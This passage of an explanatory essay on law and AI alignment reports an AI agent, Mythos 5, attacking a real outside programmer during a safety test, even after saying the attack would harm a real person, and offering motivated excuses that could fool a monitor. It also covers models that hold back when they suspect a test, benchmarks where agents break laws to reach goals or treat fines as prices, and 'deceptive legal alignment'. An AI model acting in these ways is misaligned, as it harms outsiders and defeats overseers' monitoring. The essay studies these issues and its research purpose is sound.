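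In the real case, however, all these arguments would probably fail for lack of damage, because English courts rarely award money in negligence for a purely financial loss such as a wasted afternoon. Suppose instead that the maintainer had approved the code, it had spread to a hospital that used the software, and a patient had been hurt. If AISI and Anthropic had both been careless, the patient might not have to prove that either one's mistake was enough to cause the injury. Under a principle that the UKJT endorsed for AI, it could be enough that each "materially contributed" to it. Each defendant would no doubt reply that the agent's unpredictable conduct broke the chain of causation. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports that the Law Commission had anticipated this argument.

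The statement covers only private law and harm that nobody caused deliberately, so it leaves out criminal law, where many offences require knowledge or intent, and the public law that governs what a state body such as AISI may do. No court has yet applied it.

### What the alignment researchers had ready

Alignment researchers could find out what the agent had done and some of the reasons why. An agent on a long task regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. For the follow-up in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and added facts to it, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer.

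After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with 16 added facts it still attacked in every trial. With the further addition of a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would hurt someone. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected it was being tested.

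Mythos 5 also made bad excuses. It often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI character in the exercise because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and it can fool an automated monitor. After an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic had concluded that its monitor would probably have accepted the model's excuses.

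These results partly address the comparison with ape research. A stranger had received malicious code, so people could see that something was wrong without over-interpreting a transcript.

But most of this knowledge came afterwards. AISI's ordinary network security raised the alarm after three days, but AISI had no monitor built to watch the agents during the test. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described the experiment as good science and reasonable practice, but he also thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

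### What neither field had

That disagreement matters legally because a court deciding whether AISI was careless would ask what a reasonable tester would have done, and in July 2026 there was no settled answer. AISI says its open internet access was common practice, which would help its defence, though courts can find a common practice careless. Lawyers had the concept of reasonable care and alignment researchers knew how to monitor an agent, but nobody had combined the two into a standard for dangerous tests.

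The maintainer also fell outside both fields' main categories. Much liability law deals with products and services that someone has supplied, but AISI was testing a version of the model that was not for sale. Evaluators were measuring what a model could do to a simulated network and had given less thought to people outside it. AISI warned GitHub before publishing its report and contacted others the agents had targeted. But The Record reported that the summer's incidents had raised questions about disclosure standards, and there was no settled rule on how soon testers should warn outsiders. California's SB 53 would probably not have helped, since nobody was killed or injured.

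Neither field could say what Mythos 5 "knew". If a human defendant admitted under questioning that an attack would hurt a real person, and had carried it out anyway, a jury could easily find that the defendant acted knowingly. Mythos 5 answered correctly when researchers asked it about the attack, but acted on the opposite assumption when they let it continue from the same summary. Järviniemi and colleagues can measure the gap between its answers and its actions, but they don't claim to know the cause. A lawyer can avoid the problem by judging only the humans involved, but that doesn't work if all of them were reasonably careful.

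### Incentives, training and money

Each of these gaps makes sense given what people in the two fields were paid and promoted for. Doctrinal scholars work from judgments, and a judgment requires somebody to sue. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue over the OpenAI model that broke into the company's systems that same month. A near miss in a laboratory gives a law professor even less to analyse. Legal scholars also qualify in one legal system and usually build a career there, which helps explain why so few compare the law of several continents.

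Training narrows what people in both fields notice. A law degree does not teach how an AI agent summarises its own work, and a three-month alignment fellowship is too short to cover negligence law. Each group also learns to look for a particular kind of failure. Lawyers look for an injured person with a claim, so they can miss a dangerous system that has not injured anyone yet. Many alignment researchers entered the field to prevent a catastrophe, so they can overlook smaller harms, such as a volunteer programmer's bad week.

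Funding reinforces this pattern. A professor's salary covers writing an article but not 122 test runs on the most advanced models, so lawyers mostly learn about such systems from what companies and institutes choose to publish. Alignment researchers can get funding for the runs, but largely from donors worried about extreme risks or from the companies that make the models.

AISI's own account of the July test shows how careful people can end up with a gap like this. AISI's job was to measure the most a model could do, and every restriction would have made the measurement less accurate. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

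## How have lawyers and alignment researchers begun to work together?

Some lawyers had worked with the AI safety community for years before the July 2026 incident. One of their main employers is the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), whose director advised the European Commission on the Code of Practice.

LawAI grew out of the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, where the idea came up in autumn 2018, according to *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project*. Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched it the next year as the Legal Priorities Project, with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, provided the first two rounds of funding. The founders wanted to work out which problems legal scholars should study, much as 80,000 Hours does for people choosing a career. Longtermism led them to focus on advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme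 climate change, and how institutions make decisions. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* explains that they later decided AI was the most important legal challenge, dropped the other subjects, and changed the name.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a $170,000 grant for legal research meant to reduce existential risks, and another of its grants, for $75,000, supported a summer fellowship. The Legal Priorities Project said in its 2022 annual report that it needed at least $1.1 million to continue at the same level for another year. By 2025 LawAI was spending $5.1 million a year, and its staff grew from 20 to 28 that year.

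Applications for LawAI's research fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025, a 9.5-fold increase, though the 2025 total seems to include a new winter programme. The summer fellowship alone received 4,971 applications, nearly eight times the 2024 total.

The Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR) came out of a workshop in August 2023, when more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. In *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) reported that the group saw alignment as a version of the principal–agent problem, which lawyers have dealt with for centuries. In this problem, a principal, such as an employer or client, needs someone else to act for them but cannot watch everything that person does.

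The law professor Peter Salib founded CLAIR, according to his University of Houston page, *Peter N. Salib*. Yonathan Arbel is a co-director, according to his AI Frontiers page, *Yonathan Arbel*. CLAIR gives legal scholars a place to discuss drafts and exchange ideas, and it held a writers' retreat in 2026. Salib also advises the Center for AI Safety and is a visiting fellow at LawAI, so the new legal groups share people, much as the alignment groups do.

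### Recruiting law professors

LawAI and CLAIR use methods that had already expanded alignment research. In 2024, *LawAI's Summer Research Fellowship* was open to law students and postdocs who wanted to use their careers to address risks from transformative AI. Each fellow would spend 8 to 12 weeks on a research question with a supervisor and get help with career plans. LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026* offered about 90 lawyers, students and academics free flights, rooms and meals for a July gathering in Virginia.

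Alignment researchers often recruit newcomers with a list of open problems, and Arbel and colleagues published one for lawyers. They asked, for example, whether companies that agreed to pause AI development would break antitrust law, and whether the government would owe compensation if it shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. A specialist in antitrust or constitutional law can work on these questions without learning to train a model. The Center for AI Safety was interested in providing computing power to scholars who needed to run experiments.

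MATS prepares its fellows for jobs that a company or donor must then fund, whereas all eight people who signed the list of legal questions already worked at law schools. If a workshop persuades a tenured professor to write about AI safety for the next ten years, the university pays the salary. This makes recruiting law professors cheap, and robotics law had grown in much the same way.

Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records a similar, earlier effort, a $1.5 million gift in May 2017 for a fellowship, research and meetings on advanced AI. LawAI has had more visible results. Two of its former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more accepted offers to start in 2026.

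### Law-following AI

LawAI's best-developed proposal is law-following AI. O'Keefe posted early versions on the AI Alignment Forum in 2022, and the full argument appeared in a law review as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). *Law-Following AI* argues that agents in high-stakes settings should be designed to refuse illegal actions, even when the people they work for order them to act illegally. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to the people they work for and will break the law for them when the AI is likely to get away with it.

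O'Keefe and colleagues are most worried about governments using AI agents that obey unlawful orders. Human officials sometimes refuse such orders, and replacing them with these agents would remove that protection. Suing afterwards may not help much, because officials and the state often have legal immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require anyone who wants to use an AI agent in government to show beforehand that it follows the law.

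Chopra and White suggested in 2011 that artificial agents should have a strong motivation to obey the law. But legal scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, as Anne Gardner had done with the rules of contract. Language models can read statutes and judgments as written, so an agent could look up the current law, notice when it changes, and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

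O'Keefe and colleagues also want the law to impose duties on AI agents themselves. A dog that bites someone breaks no law, though its owner may have. Unlike a dog, an AI agent can read a rule, work out what it requires and try to comply. They propose to treat the agent as a "legal actor", which owes duties but need not have any rights. It would not have to be a legal person, because it would not need to own property, vote or sue anyone.

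The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues avoids one objection to electronic personality, that robots might claim human rights. It doesn't remove the other danger, that people might use the machine to escape liability, because an agent with no property cannot pay damages. The people who make and use the agent would still have to be liable, and O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to that liability.

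Giving AI agents legal duties could make it easier to hold people liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce ruled out vicarious liability for an AI agent's acts because the agent itself cannot be liable. American law likewise makes an employer vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort. If an agent owed legal duties, a court could find that it had broken one and then hold the organisation that used it liable. A legislature would probably have to authorise that step.

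### Three ways to use law in design

Law-following AI is part of a wider field that *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls legal alignment. This field uses law to design AI systems themselves, whereas regulation sets rules for companies. The paper's 17 contributors include O'Keefe, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientist Stephen Casper. Its glossary explains terms such as "tort" for computer scientists, and the paper went through OpenReview, a reviewing platform popular in machine learning.

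Kolt and colleagues describe three pathways and illustrate each with a case:

| Pathway | Case | How to test it | How to improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rules as content | An agent builds a website and needs pictures and text | See whether it uses copyrighted material without permission | Give it tools that check licences |
| Legal interpretation as method | A user wants to unmask anonymous accounts, but the system's instructions say "respect privacy" | See whether it considers similar cases and the purpose of the instruction | Train it on examples of legal reasoning |
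| Legal concepts as structure | An assistant handles a user's financial transactions | See whether it exceeds its authority or asks when unsure | Block certain actions unless the user has authorised them |

Interpretation matters even when no statute applies, because AI companies already steer their models with written principles. A principle such as "uphold fairness" is at least as vague as most laws, and judges have spent centuries working out how to apply vague words to new facts.

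Suppose a care home uses an agent to keep its records. An inspector is coming tomorrow, and the manager tells the agent to fill in three months of fire alarm tests that nobody carried out. A henchman would estimate the chance that the inspector would check the entries against the alarm's log, and write them only if it was low. An agent that followed legal rules would refuse however low the chance was, because the records would be fraudulent. It could still schedule a test for this afternoon and help the manager write an honest explanation for the missing tests.

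Now suppose the manager says that staff did test the alarms but forgot to write it down. The agent has to interpret the record-keeping rule. If its purpose is to let inspectors know what happened and when, a late entry may be acceptable as long as it is clearly marked as late and says who did the test. The agent could ask who did each test before writing anything.

The third pathway helps if the manager insists. Under agency law, the agent works for the company that owns the home, and a manager has no authority to order a fraud on the company's behalf. This suggests the agent should ask someone more senior. It is less clear whether the agent should ever tell the inspector. O'Keefe and colleagues' basic proposal is that agents should refuse to break the law, and an agent that reported people to the authorities would be a much more controversial product.

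Legal alignment also brings back computational law. Kolt and colleagues list formal models of legal reasoning among the possible technical methods, citing Gardner's 1987 book. Katie Atkinson, who has long built such models, was one of the 32 contributors to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Robotics lawyers and computational lawyers had mostly ignored each other for decades, but they now have a reason to talk about how machines can be made to obey the law.

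### Bad laws, foreign laws and unclear laws

One objection to law-following AI is that some laws are evil. Kolt and colleagues answer that a well-aligned system would not comply with a law that supported genocide or slavery. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority with too little political power to change it. If agents could choose which laws to follow, they or their developers would gain a power that nobody voted to give them. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights as a possible standard, but this will help only where those rights are clear.

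The objection is weaker against an agent that only refuses to act illegally, because its developer can also let it refuse cruel but legal orders. The objection remains strong when a law requires action, such as a law that anyone who learns of a forbidden political meeting must report it.

Countries' laws also conflict. If a user in one country asks an agent to publish an insult about a ruler in another, the post might be legal in the user's country but a crime in the ruler's. The developer and the servers may be in two other countries. Courts already have rules for deciding which country's law applies, and an agent could use the user's location and any contract as evidence. But courts can take months to decide, while an agent may have seconds. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose which law applies.

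When a law is unclear, some judges give most weight to its wording and others to its purpose, so a developer who trains an agent to use one method also affects what the agent concludes the law requires. A higher court can correct a judge who misreads a law, but if a widely used model misreads it, thousands of agents may make the same mistake before any court hears a case. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that agents need not obey every law perfectly. O'Keefe's group cares most about obedience to central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and is open to letting an agent take some legal risks.

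Perfect obedience to the law might be undesirable. Legislators write rules knowing that people will sometimes break them and that the police will not catch everyone. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit, even with a dying passenger, would follow the rule more strictly than most people want. Contributors to the 2025 workshop discussed this problem and what standard of care an AI agent should have to meet.

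### Do current models obey the law?

Most tests of AI and law measure whether a model can do legal work, such as finding a precedent. A model could do that well and still break the law, so researchers have begun to test separately whether models obey it.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents innocent requests that they can carry out either legally or illegally, in areas such as data protection, discrimination and scientific integrity. The tests found that current alignment methods do not make agents as legally reliable as they need to be. The tests did not cover long tasks, in which an agent might break the law at one of many steps.

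LARA, a tool made by Aithos, puts an agent in a simulated business where it can send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. In each scenario, the agent can reach its goal only by breaking a particular EU rule, and a panel of AI judges reads the transcript to decide whether it did. Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* reported that twelve models complied in between 7 and 54 percent of scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. Each rule tested was violated by a majority of the models. The violations included covert manipulation and inferring people's emotions.

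LARA's scenarios force a choice between the goal and the law, so these percentages do not show how often agents break the law in ordinary office work. AI judges may also misread a transcript or a statute, and newer models have come out since the test in May 2026. Still, the best model chose the goal over the law almost half the time.

*Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a follow-up to LARA, reports that a clear instruction to comply does not solve the problem, and that a business that uses an agent can be liable even if it told the agent to obey the law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) compared agents with people on tasks where both could choose between copyrighted and lawful material. Without special instructions, people and agents broke the rules at similar rates. When the researchers told both to respect intellectual property,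 the agents were substantially more likely than the people to choose copyrighted material. The comparison with people helps separate a weakness of AI agents from ordinary human carelessness.

Threatening a penalty can make AI models less likely to follow a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve language models as purchasing assistants for a company. Each model's instructions included an environmental rule that required certified suppliers for large purchases, but these suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the rule came with a stated fine, models could treat the fine as a price. Suppose a certified supplier charges $20,000, another charges $11,000, and the fine is $2,400. Breaking the rule then saves $6,600 after the fine, so a model that compares only costs will recommend it.

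O'Keefe and colleagues expect a henchman to reason this way, though nobody had designed these models to be henchmen. Okamoto and colleagues tested the models against three theories, which hold that people obey the law because they fear punishment, because they respect legitimate authority, or because of the message a law sends about right and wrong. Each theory explained some of the models' behavior. Results also varied by model, so a company's choice of purchasing assistant affects how likely the assistant is to break the law.

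There is less evidence on whether legal reasoning makes models safer. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which He and colleagues used judges' rules of interpretation and government agencies' methods for refining regulations to reduce ambiguity in the principles that guide AI models. Better interpretation would help with cases like the late entries at the care home. It alone would not have stopped Mythos 5, which could describe an attack as harmful to a real person and then carried it out.

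### Doubts about money and regulation

A sceptic could worry that lawyers are now serving their funders' agenda. LawAI's founders began with a longtermist view of which problems mattered and then looked for lawyers to work on them. CLAIR's founders list questions in eleven areas, including tax and environmental law but not employment or discrimination law, so the list offers little to a job applicant whom software unfairly rejects.

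The two fields also share donors. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn's money went to alignment groups such as MIRI ($1.6 million) and METR ($548,000), according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology was to get $150,000 and the Legal Safety Lab $101,000. These two legal grants make up less than 1 percent of the $34.3 million total, but sums of this size matter a great deal in a field where most scholars have no grants.

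LawAI says it is independent and has a diverse group of donors, but it doesn't name them in the finance section of its annual report. Kolt and colleagues disclose money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and the Israel Science Foundation, a public funder. Their survey covers discrimination and fraud as well as catastrophe. The available evidence therefore suggests that donors influence which questions lawyers take up, but gives little reason to think they dictate the answers.

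Another fear is that companies will use legal alignment to avoid regulation. A developer might tell legislators that new rules are unnecessary because its agents already obey the law, or tell a court that it did all it could. Kolt and colleagues say repeatedly that legal alignment is no substitute for regulation and does not excuse a developer or user from responsibility, but companies can ignore that warning. The test results are a better safeguard for now, because no developer can credibly claim that its agents reliably obey the law.

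Henry Thompson, an economist and 2025 LawAI fellow, gives this fear some theoretical support. Thompson's model suggests that budgets and government sanctions can make an agent with bad goals behave normally, and that technical and institutional alignment are substitutes. If so, a company could argue that good design reduces the need for law, just as good law reduces the need for good design.

### Can law guide a system smarter than its lawyers?

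Some of these lawyers would rely less on an agent's willingness to obey. Salib studies "law as an alignment technology", according to Forethought's *Peter Salib*. Legal systems give corporations and states reasons to behave, even though their aims often conflict with the public interest, and Salib wants to extend this to AI. He and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued for giving AI systems some private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts, which O'Keefe and colleagues' legal actors do not need. The aim is to let humans and AI systems make promises that each side has reason to trust.

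Both approaches become harder as systems become more capable. Incentives work only if the agent expects to be caught and the penalty outweighs the gain, as the purchasing experiment showed on a small scale, while design must produce an agent that obeys the law even when nobody is checking. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines whether such design is technically feasible and whether existing law has models for an AI with legal duties. Kolt and colleagues warn of "deceptive legal alignment", in which a system passes its tests but breaks the law in ways that are hard to detect.

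A very capable system might also obey every word of the law and still do great harm. It could search statutes for "legal zero-days", loopholes that nobody has noticed, much as hackers search software for unknown flaws. Human lawyers exploit loopholes too, but legislators usually have time to close the worst ones. Some actions that are harmless when one person takes them could disrupt a market if millions of agents took them at once, before legislators thought to forbid them.

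Kolt and colleagues offer three reasons for optimism about legal alignment. Law already governs multinational corporations and large bureaucracies, which no single person fully understands. AI systems should get better at legal reasoning as their general abilities improve, and capable systems could help find and repair loopholes. The comparison with corporations is the weakest of the three reasons, because a corporation acts through people whom a court can question, fine or send to prison. Kolt and colleagues call these reasons "hopeful predictions" and expect legal alignment to provide only a minimum standard of safety.
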